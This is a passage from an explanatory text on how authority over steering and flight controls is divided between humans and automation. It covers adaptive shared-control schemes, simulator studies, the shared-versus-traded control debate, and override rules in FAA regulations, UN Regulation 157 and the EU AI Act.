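The motor in the Michigan experiment had fixed settings, so the results do not show whether a machine should vary its weight. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected they had made the motor too stiff for cases where the automation missed an obstacle, and they suggested testing a version that adapts to the driver.

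### Yielding to opposition

The simplest reason for a machine to reduce its weight is that the driver keeps steering against it. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that mixes the two steering inputs and adjusts their weights with a cooperation index. If δd is the driver's steering input and δc the controller's, the index is the integral of their product over a recent interval:

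C = ∫ δd(t) · δc(t) dt

When driver and machine steer the same way, the index is positive and the machine's weight rises, which relieves the driver of some of the work. When they steer in opposite directions, the index is negative and the driver gets the dominant share of control. The machine's steering comes from adaptive dynamic programming, a method by which a controller learns to reduce its expected future penalties, but its weight follows this preset relation to the index.

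Such a rule would have yielded to the Lion Air captain, but it gives the driver more authority because she disagrees with the machine, whether or not she is right. A panicking driver who swerves towards oncoming traffic would get more authority the longer she did so. The rule also raises the machine's weight when the driver and the machine agree on a mistake.

If the automation yields whenever the driver opposes it, the two can get stuck in a cycle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes a simulator steering mode that cut the automation's authority to zero when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N·m, and restored it gradually once the torque had stayed below that level for a second. Suppose the two springs follow this rule, with the driver's target still at 0° and the machine's at 20°. As the machine's stiffness rises from zero, it pulls the wheel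 off centre. At 1.9°, when the machine's stiffness is only about 0.63 N·m/rad, the driver's torque reaches 0.2 N·m and the machine's authority drops to zero. The wheel returns to 0°, the driver relaxes, and a second later the machine starts pulling again.

Unless the machine changes its target, the cycle can continue indefinitely, as it did with MCAS. A higher threshold or a longer wait would only slow it down.

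Cutting the machine's torque suddenly is dangerous too. A driver who keeps the wheel straight against a stiffness of 18 is pushing with 6.28 N·m, as though her own target were 60° to the left. If the torque vanishes, the wheel starts to swing towards that angle before she can react. The MD-11 crews faced a similar hazard when force on the controls disconnected their autopilot. A designer can prevent the jolt by fading the torque out, but when the torque is wrong, the driver then has to push against it for longer.

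### Holding firm when the risk is high

A machine that always yields to opposition is no help to a driver who has not seen the danger. Izadi and colleagues therefore had the machine choose its stiffness by balancing agreement against safety. Let h and m be the torque commands of the driver and the machine, and let ε be the smallest torque that would make the manoeuvre safe. In simplified form, the machine minimises this cost over the next two seconds:

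cost = | |h + m| − ε | + |h − m|

The term with ε penalises a combined torque that differs from what safety requires, and |h − m| penalises disagreement between driver and machine. In the simulation, the machine softened its response when its command opposed the driver's. Raising ε made the machine oppose the driver more strongly.

The formula has a serious weakness, because |h + m| measures the size of the combined torque but not its direction. A driver who steers firmly into an obstacle can therefore satisfy the safety term as well as one who steers firmly away. Izadi and colleagues also assumed that ε was known, although the difficult part of the problem is working out which manoeuvre is safe.

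*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) bases control authority on the driver's stiffness. In its simulations, the machine yields when her stiffness is high and takes the lead when it is too low to get the car around an obstacle. A limp grip is a fair sign that a driver is not going to swerve, but a firm grip is poor evidence that she has seen the obstacle, since people also tense up when a wheel moves unexpectedly. The Active Safety drivers held on tightly and steered into obstacles they could not see, and a machine following this rule would have yielded to them.

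Weighting by risk can oscillate as well. Once the machine has steered clear, its risk estimate falls and it lowers its own weight. A driver who still has not seen the obstacle then steers back towards the centre of the lane, and the risk rises again. The designer can keep the machine's weight high until the car has passed the obstacle, but if the detection was false, the driver has to struggle against the machine until then.

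### Following the driver's state

*Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) divides authority according to the condition of both the driver and the automation. The automation needs enough authority to guide the driver, but not so much that she loses command. If its performance degrades, she immediately needs a larger share of authority to compensate.

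The driver and the machine may both be impaired at once. The two weights add up to one, so reducing the machine's share because a sensor has failed gives more of the steering to the driver, even if she is looking at her phone. No choice of weights can turn two bad steering commands into a good one, so the car would have to slow down or stop.

Some production cars already have cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road. A weight based directly on her gaze would change whenever she checked a mirror. Averaging over several seconds would steady it, but the system would then respond late to real distraction. Another limit appeared in the Toulouse work on attentional tunnelling, where an operator who noticed the battery warning had the same high score as one who missed it.

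A driver's state changes especially fast just after she takes over from automation. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded those first seconds with motion sensors on the pedals and steering wheel of a full-scale simulator. The researchers used the recordings to ground a computational model of the driver. A controller with a reliable model of this kind could return control to her at the pace she recovers, but it would still need evidence that the model fits the individual driver.

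### Inferring what the driver intends

The machine can also reduce the conflict by moving its target rather than pulling less hard. Suppose it infers that the driver is passing an obstacle on the other side and moves its target from 20° to 5°. If the machine's stiffness stays at 18, the wheel now rests at 3.75° and the driver holds only 0.39 N·m, compared with 1.57 N·m before.

Researchers have tried several sources of evidence for the driver's intent. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave their path planner the current steering angle so that its plans would match what the driver was doing. Abbink, in the Delft debate paper, describes systems that use the driver's corrections to update the machine's path. Mirror checks, which Itoh used to predict lane changes, are another possible clue.

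The steering angle results from both the driver's torque and the machine's. If the driver relaxes and the machine pulls the wheel to the right, a planner that uses only the angle may wrongly infer that she intends to go right. Measuring her torque separately reduces this problem but doesn't reveal why she is applying it. A drowsy driver drifting out of her lane may produce much the same torque as one who is changing lanes slowly, so a machine that adopts the driver's path in both cases will help steer the drowsy driver off the road.

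Mutual adjustment can also fail when both sides are competent. If the driver plans to steer left around an obstacle and the machine plans to steer right, each may switch to the other's plan at the same time, so they still disagree. A delay on one side, or a rule that one side keeps its plan near an obstacle, would prevent this simultaneous switch.

Izadi and colleagues planned to simplify the problem in their simulator by having participants follow a path drawn in advance and by estimating arm stiffness from grip force. This is a sensible way to test the rest of a controller, but no such path is available when driving on the road.

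### Treating the conflict as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Applied to steering, it gives the driver and the machine a cost each, usually for straying from their preferred path and for steering effort. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) shifts authority by changing how much each side's path matters in the calculation. With α between 0 and 1, the weights are:

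Qd = α · Qd,max and Qm = (1 − α) · Qm,max

During a takeover, α rises and authority passes from the machine to the driver. Both have access to the car's state and follow predefined paths, and each can sense the other's input through the wheel.

A single steering decision shows how this works. Let the driver contribute a steering effort ud and the machine um, measured so that the wheel angle is x = ud + um. The driver wants 0° and has the cost Qd·x² + ud². The machine's target is 20°, so its cost is Qm·(x − 20)² + um². They are in equilibrium when neither can lower its own cost by changing only its own effort. This happens when ud = −Qd·x and um = Qm·(20 − x), which gives:

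x = 20·Qm / (1 + Qd + Qm)

This is the spring formula with an extra 1 for the penalty on effort. If both maximum weights are 9, the wheel angle falls steadily from 18° at α = 0 to 9° at α = 0.5 and 0° at α = 1.

The transition is smooth only if the driver behaves as modeled. At α = 0.5, the machine contributes 49.5° of effort, a figure based on the driver contributing 40.5° the other way. If she has let go of the wheel, the 49.5° remains, far beyond the machine's target. A real controller would recalculate many times a second and limit this overshoot, but repeated corrections based on a wrong model of the driver can make the car weave. The designer can set Qd in the computer but cannot control how much the driver cares about her path.

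### Experiments with fixed and varying authority

*Linking Behaviour and Perception* reports a Delft simulator study that compared two modes of guidance. In one, driver and automation applied torque together throughout. In the other, the guidance disappeared when the driver opposed it, under the 0.2 N·m rule, which the researchers class as traded control. Twenty-four people made four runs in each mode, driving at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road where they had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. In every run, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist.

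| With the mode that yields, compared with constant guidance | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Maximum steering torque | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 lower | 0.03 |
| Conflict between the two torques | 0.10 lower | 0.42 |

Yielding was meant to keep the driver from having to fight the automation, but the conflict between their torques was about the same in both modes, and drivers came closer to hitting the motorcyclist when the automation yielded. One possible explanation is that constant guidance in the other mode kept drivers' hands busy, so they felt the automation's mistake sooner. The difference in reaction time warrants some caution because the researchers timed the driver's response from the start of opposing torques in one mode and from the transfer of authority in the other. The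 time to collision does not have this problem, and it was also worse when the automation yielded.

The researchers chose two simple designs to provoke different reactions and do not present either as the state of the art. They consider the results preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from university circles. Drivers felt less understood by the automation when the torque conflict was greater. They also reported feeling more in control in runs where they had reacted later, so feeling in control may not be a reliable sign of safety.

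In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers used some of the help from constant haptic steering guidance to go faster. They averaged 113.3 km/h with it and 105.7 km/h without it. When the guidance faded above a set speed, it no longer made them drive faster. Varying the strength of the guidance worked well here, perhaps because speed is easy to measure and the machine did not have to determine whether it or the driver was right.

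In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the automation's authority over a course of training. People learned to drive a simulated racing circuit with full steering assistance, with none, or with assistance that faded as they improved. At the highest level of assistance, the steering motor cancelled the driver's torque, so the automation had complete control. As the level fell, the motor first stopped cancelling the driver's torque, then reduced its own guidance, and finally reproduced only the feel of the road. Drivers who trained with the fading assistance performed better and more consistently than the other two groups.

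The level changed only between runs, so the racing result applies to teaching and offers no evidence on what to do during a conflict. None of these three experiments varied the weight by estimated risk or inferred intent. Muslim and Itoh's mixed system did vary its steering resistance with the hazard, but when the machine could detect every danger, drivers had fewer collisions under fixed hard protection.

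### Shared control against traded control

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated these options in front of their students for ten years before writing down their arguments. Abbink defends haptic shared control, which his laboratory has studied since 2002. He argues that it lets drivers feel what the automation is doing and correct it without switching it off, whereas traded control makes them supervisors who lose track of the situation and then have to take back the wheel at short notice.

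His most striking evidence is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those supervising the automation left the road. De Winter replies that such a badly timed, complete failure is rare. He is right that the experiment cannot give an accident rate, but it does show what happens when a supervising driver gets no warning.

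De Winter argues against shared control, starting with its modest benefits. On a narrow road in the Melman study, haptic guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. But the driver has to put up with opposing torques whenever she and the automation disagree, for example about a lane change. He considers some conflict inevitable because no system can predict her intentions perfectly. Drivers annoyed by these conflicts may switch the system off and lose its benefits.

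Not all drivers are annoyed by the guidance. Tsoi and colleagues, also cited in *Buzz Buzz*, found that haptic guidance increased the torque at the beginning of a lane change, but drivers kept to their lane better than with manual steering and felt comfortable and in control. In a test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers preferred the shared mode, in which they had to push against the automation, to the traded mode, in which they took over and switched it off.

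The two sides also disagree about how shared control affects drivers' skills once the guidance is gone. Abbink expects continuous steering to preserve them. De Winter cites motor-learning research in which physical guidance failed to help people learn a movement and sometimes hindered them. He adds that drivers who alternate between guided and unguided cars have to adjust to a different steering feel each time. He considers it speculative to claim that shared control does less damage to skills, but his own suggestion that it may do more is also speculative. The racing experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people learn better when guidance fades than when it stays constant.

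Reliance is a problem for both designs. After weighing the two positions, Petermeijer finds little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel are also paying attention to the road. The faster driving in Melman's study shows that people can come to depend on haptic guidance while still holding the wheel.

De Winter's boldest argument concerns emergencies. He takes collision rates from a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues in which automatic steering avoided a pedestrian, and supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. For 1,000 emergencies, he expects these totals:

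| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone, with the driver's wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

He argues that automation alone would cause fewer collisions even if it steered wrongly in 25% of emergencies. The figures are strong evidence against letting a driver weaken a correct evasive manoeuvre. But they cover only real emergencies, not false swerves in ordinary traffic, which raise the same problem as false braking. A driver whose wheel is disconnected could do nothing about a false swerve.

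Abbink thinks emergency systems fall outside the debate, because he defines shared control as covering tasks that either side could do alone, and these systems act when a human no longer has time. De Winter accuses him of using the definition to exclude the strongest counterexample. A car could use both, with shared control for keeping in lane and an automatic takeover in the last second before a collision. The paper notes that this would need more research on how the two should interact.

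Sharing can also make a trade of control less abrupt. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues proposed returning the wheel to the driver by gradually lowering the machine's haptic authority instead of switching it off. Whether that helps may depend on who starts the handover. In a simulator study, *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) found that handovers started by the automation worked better if it kept a larger share of control during them, but that when the driver started the handover, reducing her authority worsened both her performance and her comfort. A driver who starts the handover probably has a reason and is already paying attention.

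Outside driving, the choice between shared and switching control may matter less. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two for people steering a telepresence robot through a virtual forest and reported similar outcomes. In one experiment, participants also had to report the animals they saw, to test whether sharing the steering left them more attention for other work. The operator of a slow robot has more time to recover from an awkward handover than a driver at 100 km/h.

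Petermeijer's compromise also depends on how much warning the driver gets. On a motorway in good conditions, the automation can warn her well before it needs her, so traded control is safe enough and lets her rest. In busier surroundings, it may fail with little notice, so she needs to be steering already, under shared control. In the most complex traffic, she has to drive manually. His curves of performance against complexity are hypothetical, and they shift as automation improves. In a city, nobody knows how many seconds the driver will have, so he would have her keep her hands on or near the wheel, whichever scheme the car uses.

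## Predictability, responsibility and the rules on human override

Pressing the brake has the same effect on cruise control every time, so a driver knows what to expect. But if her car adjusts its steering torque to the estimated danger, she can't know in advance how hard the wheel will push back. Supporters of preset authority can admit that a fixed rule sometimes gives control to the wrong side and still prefer it, because people can learn it, train for it and plan around it.

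### The case for a fixed rule

Suppose a car's steering yields to the driver only if the estimated danger is low, she is looking at the road and the sensors are working. These three yes-or-no conditions produce eight possible situations, and a fourth condition would make sixteen. A driver who memorised them all still could not predict the car's response without knowing how the computer currently classifies the traffic and her gaze. In the Toulouse flight simulator, the autopilot's behaviour confused most of the pilots even though they could recite its logic.

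Rare exceptions are hard to learn from experience. A driver whose steering wheel has responded normally through thousands of lane changes has good reason to think something has broken when it suddenly resists. Muslim and Itoh found that practice helps, but most car owners never use a simulator, whereas airline pilots train in one regularly.

A fixed rule is also easier to certify. Engineers can check that the brake pedal releases the throttle without testing how well the car recognises pedestrians. If authority depends on that recognition, an error can change who controls the car as well as what it does, and engineers have to test both effects together. People outside the vehicle may also rely on the rule. For example, a crew that follows its TCAS advisory is safe only if the other crew follows its own.

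Faulty data is a bigger problem than complexity. A controller that chooses between human and machine has to be right more often than the fixed rule it replaces, and it has to do this during conflicts, when something has usually gone wrong already. Suppose the human is right in 80 of 100 conflicts and the machine in the other 20. Always obeying the human gives 20 wrong outcomes, while a controller that picks the right side 95% of the time gives five.

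Suppose that a false sensor reading, which the controller also uses, causes 60 of the 80 conflicts where the machine is wrong. The controller will wrongly favor the machine in all 60, as it would have done with MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. It still makes two mistakes in the other 40 conflicts, for a total of 62 mistakes.

| Who prevails | Wrong outcomes if the controller has its own data | Wrong outcomes if it shares the faulty sensor |
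|---|---|---|
| Always the human | 20 | 20 |
| Always the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Whichever side the controller picks | 5 | 62 |

These figures are invented, and nobody has counted enough real conflicts to replace them. They also give every wrong outcome equal weight, although hitting a truck is far worse than missing a motorway exit. But they show that a controller's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value, because a shared sensor concentrates the controller's mistakes in the conflicts where the human most needs to win.

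The argument supports a fixed rule, but not necessarily one that favours the human. If the machine were right in 80 of the 100 conflicts, the best fixed rule would be to obey the machine. The same reasoning supports giving the machine authority when a fighter pilot has blacked out, and it underlies the probability argument for automatic braking.

### Limiting the shifts and announcing them

Designers who want authority to vary can address much of this by allowing only a few shifts, telling the operator when one happens and defining exactly when she gets control back. Most people could learn a rule with one exception, for example that the driver controls the car's steering unless she is about to steer into a collision.

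The return of control needs the most care. Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on the European automated-driving project HAVEit, describe two ways driver and car can disagree about who is driving. Each may act as if the other is in control, so that nobody steers, or each may act as if it is in control itself, so that they steer against each other. The researchers consider the first error more dangerous because a car that nobody is steering may crash, whereas a driver who is steering against the car can still take over completely.

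HAVEit's designers therefore used *interlocked* transitions, in which the car gave up control only after detecting clear evidence that the driver had taken it. The evidence could be her hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press. If she did not respond in time, the car stopped safely and waited. Flemisch and colleagues report that drivers understood and accepted these handovers when driver drowsiness caused the car to start them.

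This approach works less well for takeovers in the last second before a crash. A driver cannot read an announcement in that time, so she has to know about the exception beforehand. Since engineers would still write the list of shifts in advance, much of the dispute is about how many conditions a rule should have and which data should determine them.

### Responsible for a machine's decisions

Predictability matters more when the operator has to answer for the result. US aviation rule 91.3 gives the pilot in command direct responsibility for the aircraft's operation and final authority over it. Aerospace America (2026) reports a conference talk in which Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued that current automation separates authority from responsibility. A pilot can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it. "But the human cannot delegate responsibility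 for the safe outcome," she said, and this also applies to remote pilots.

Pritchett argues that designers let automation act freely and leave human operators to supervise it, notice subtle problems and take over at once in situations they rarely practise. A National Research Council report had already pointed out in 1951 that people are bad at watching for rare failures. Pritchett also objects that most automation cannot detect its own limits. She wants it to report what it is doing and why, and to request help before it reaches those limits.

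According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, a figure that accident reports leave out. Pilots usually deal with these malfunctions quietly as part of the job, which is a good reason to keep a capable human in the cockpit with the power to intervene. The figure is weaker evidence about conflicts between pilot and automation, because it counts equipment failures, not how often a pilot is right to overrule a working system.

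An operator can also have final authority in law without full authority over the controls. When Captain Sullenberger landed on the Hudson, US law made him the final authority over the aircraft, but he had no time to overrule the software that was weakening his commands.

The mismatch also creates work, since a pilot who answers for what the automation does has to keep checking it. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, Johnson used a computer model of an airliner's arrival and approach to estimate this work. It covered four ways of dividing tasks between pilot and automation, from highly automated to mostly manual. Wherever the automation had authority over a function for which the pilot was responsible, the model gave the pilot extra monitoring. The researchers could then compare designs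 by the number of checks and the time they took. Both pilot and automation were simulated, so the counts predict workload but don't show whether real pilots would do all the checking.

Drivers are in a similar position when they supervise driver control assistance systems, which steer or control speed. The United Nations rules on these systems state that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must constantly monitor the road and the system.

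### Keeping ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent

Flemisch and colleagues turn this complaint into a requirement for designers. They distinguish four things. *Ability* is having the means and skill to do a task, including enough time. *Authority* is what an agent is allowed to do. *Control* is actually influencing what happens. *Responsibility* is being answerable for it. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they are able to do. If each is expressed as a share of the task, this gives:

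responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Control should also go to an agent with enough ability and authority to exercise it, and whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. When a machine has control, its share of the responsibility should fall on the people and companies behind it.

Flemisch and colleagues also separate the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it, which is close to what the Toulouse group calls meta-authority. For example, a car may be allowed to suggest that the driver hand over the steering without being allowed to take it.

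Consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a truck beside her. The car detects the truck, ignores her steering for two seconds and then gives the wheel back. A consistent arrangement would look like this:

| Stage | Able to steer safely | Authority over steering | In control | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lane change | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| She steers towards the truck | Car | Car | Car | Carmaker |
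| The truck has gone | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |

If the law holds the driver responsible for the whole journey, the middle row is inconsistent, because for two seconds she is responsible for steering she cannot influence. Rule 91.3 creates the same problem for pilots. If a pilot always has all the responsibility, the inequality requires her always to have all the authority and all the ability. No pilot always has all the ability, because anyone can black out or lack the time to react. Unless some responsibility moves with authority, the design will sometimes violate this requirement.

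The HAVEit team deliberately broke this rule by letting the driver take back control in an emergency, even though the car had taken over because she would react too slowly. Flemisch and colleagues explain that the law at the time required that a driver always be able to override the automation.

The requirement also depends on judging ability correctly, which the car cannot do if its sensor has detected a truck that is not there. The inequality is therefore more useful for reviewing a design before use, or an accident afterwards, than for deciding who should steer at a given moment. A designer can check in advance how such a false detection would change the middle row.

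### Which rules depend on conditions

Current rules mix fixed human authority with exceptions that depend on the situation:

| Rule or guidance | Power that stays with the human | What depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US rule 25.1329, on autopilots in large aeroplanes | Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot quickly | The autopilot has to avoid unsafe speeds |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The driver can normally override it by steering or braking | The force she needs, and whether the car may suppress her input |
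| EASA's guidance on machine learning | The user keeps full authority over simpler systems | More advanced systems may hold part of the authority |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A person can override or stop a high-risk system | How much oversight is appropriate |

### Overriding an airliner's autopilot

US rule 25.1329 applies to flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Its current text comes from a 2006 FAA amendment, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*, which was meant to correct vulnerabilities in these systems. *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the US government's online eCFR, requires a quick-disconnect control on both pilots' control wheels. In the Toulouse vocabulary, this gives each pilot preemptability over the autopilot.

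When the crew applies an override force without disconnecting the autopilot, the rule requires only that the autopilot not "create a potential hazard". It does not require the autopilot to disconnect or the stronger force to prevail. By contrast, the US rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), requires the automatic pilot to be designed so that one pilot can overpower it.

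The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on meeting the aeroplane rule, accepts two designs. In the first, the autopilot disconnects when a pilot applies a force that clearly shows an intention to overpower it. The FAA says 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) has worked on some aircraft in phases of flight other than the approach. In the second, the autopilot stays connected, provided that neither sustained force nor a sudden release is dangerous.

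Even below the disconnection force, the automatic trim should not keep moving against the pilot so that the aircraft moves violently once the autopilot disconnects. Something much like this happened at Nagoya, where the stabiliser kept tilting while the first officer pushed. The guidance allows higher disconnection forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid disconnecting the autopilot by accident. Crews have the least height to spare in these phases, so a manufacturer who raises the threshold has to show that it is safe for a pilot to push just below it.

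The rule also limits the disturbance when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions it must be minor, with no significant loss of safety margin. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be severe enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Every disconnection must trigger a warning that both pilots can see and hear.

Sometimes the crew need a warning before the autopilot disconnects. An autopilot can compensate for ice or unbalanced fuel until it reaches the limit of its authority. When it disconnects, the aircraft immediately rolls or pitches, and the crew may not have noticed anything wrong until then. The FAA's remedy, which it calls "bark before bite", is to alert the crew while they still have time to put their hands on the controls and take over deliberately.

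Several of the other recommendations match conflicts that the Toulouse researchers studied. The guidance specifically recommends that the display announce altitude capture, because the same pilot action may have a different effect in that mode, as it did for the MD-88 captain. It also recommends a clear indication when the pilot's commands contradict each other, such as a climb rate combined with a target altitude below the aircraft. Because a change on the mode display may not be enough to get a busy crew's attention, it recommends an alert where missing the change would be dangerous.

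The rule also requires a means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable speed range, so the autopilot may abandon the climb or descent the pilot selected. This authority is much weaker than that of Airbus flight-envelope protections, because the pilot can disconnect the autopilot, whereas the protections remain active in manual flight.

### Overriding automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 goes further in making authority depend on conditions. It covers cars and other vehicles that drive themselves in a lane, and in some versions change lanes, at up to 130 km/h. The driver may switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. The details below come from a version published by the UN's Economic Commission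 for Europe (UNECE) that took effect in January 2023.

The driver can normally override the steering by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough. The thresholds must prevent accidental overrides and must vary with criteria that include whether she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or her head movements are directed mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer chooses the thresholds and must justify them to the testing body. The regulation does not specify which way they should vary, though it would make sense to require more force from a driver who is watching a film.

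A regulator has already approved the idea that the driver's state should affect her authority. But the evidence it accepts of the driver's state is weak, because a driver can look at the road without taking it in, as several operators in the Toulouse robot experiment did with the alerts.

The driver also overrides the system by braking harder than it does. If she is holding the wheel, this switches automated driving off. Otherwise, the system keeps steering and prompts her to take over, because switching off would leave nobody steering. A driver may also override with the accelerator, provided this doesn't make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

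The regulation makes an exception to all of these overrides. If the car detects an imminent collision risk caused by the driver's input, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the risk has passed. The exception permits hard protection, which the law prevented the HAVEit team from using.

Because the regulation says "may", manufacturers can choose whether a car ignores or obeys a driver's dangerous swerve, and either design can meet this part of the regulation. A driver who changes cars could get the opposite behaviour without knowing. The list of information that the car must show includes emergency manoeuvres but has no separate entry for a suppressed input. If the car ignored her steering without starting a manoeuvre, she might take it for a fault.

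A false detection could also make the car ignore a correct input from the driver. Limiting suppression to risks that the driver's input creates helps, because the car is then not allowed to ignore the driver for dangerous traffic alone.

### How the driver gets control back

UN Regulation 157 specifies the return of control in much more detail than the Toulouse controller did. When the system needs the driver, for example because it has failed or the motorway is about to end, it issues a *transition demand*:

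| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or similar warning, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger, with a warning she can feel if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds or later | Starts braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on, if she has not taken over |
| After it has stopped | Switches the system off and stays put until the driver moves the car |

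After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. Otherwise, a car that stays at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds, then needs about another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit. The driver can regain control during this time by using one of the ordinary overrides, or by taking hold of the wheel if the car confirms that she is attentive. This resembles HAVEit's interlocked transition.

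The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available. At least two signs, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If not, the car warns her, and at most 15 seconds later it issues the transition demand. If a driver lost consciousness just after the last confirmation and each step took as long as allowed, the car would drive for 45 seconds before the demand and at least another ten before it began to stop. On a motorway the automation can probably cope for that long. Car and driver therefore have time to exchange control in an orderly way, which they don't have when a driver is swerving towards a truck.

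When automated driving ends, the car must not switch by itself to another function that continuously steers or controls its speed. This prevents the driver from thinking she has full control when she has only partial control. However, the car may gradually reduce corrective steering assistance, and emergency braking must stay on.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction. The two words mean different things in the detailed rules, where a driver can override the car's braking while the system continues to steer.

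### Rules written for artificial intelligence

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that classifies systems by how they work with people. In *cooperation*, the system carries out tasks to help the user reach her own goal, and she keeps full authority. In *collaboration*, the two work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks between them in real time. The system may hold part of the authority, while the user supervises it and can intervene. Collaboration comes close to what the Toulouse group proposed in 2009. The guidance is for developers of such systems and does not by itself allow an airline to fly with one.

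The EU AI Act covers many more uses. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article does not specify how quickly an override must work or what happens when the human is wrong.

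The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 will still not apply directly to an airliner's autopilot or a car's steering, because the Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles to their own legislation. However, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation, so Article 14 may still have an indirect effect.

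### Certifying what nobody can test completely

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are relevant to the argument that only fixed rules are practical to certify. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the work, explains that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, a *safety case* (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road.

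This suits systems whose behaviour depends on too many conditions to test one by one. Monitoring could also supply figures that accident reports cannot, if manufacturers recorded every time a person and a vehicle gave conflicting commands and what happened next. But a regulator can accept a safety case that no driver has read, so even a well-argued case does not make the vehicle more predictable to the person inside it, which was half the reason for wanting a fixed rule.

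The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. In this final stage, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.
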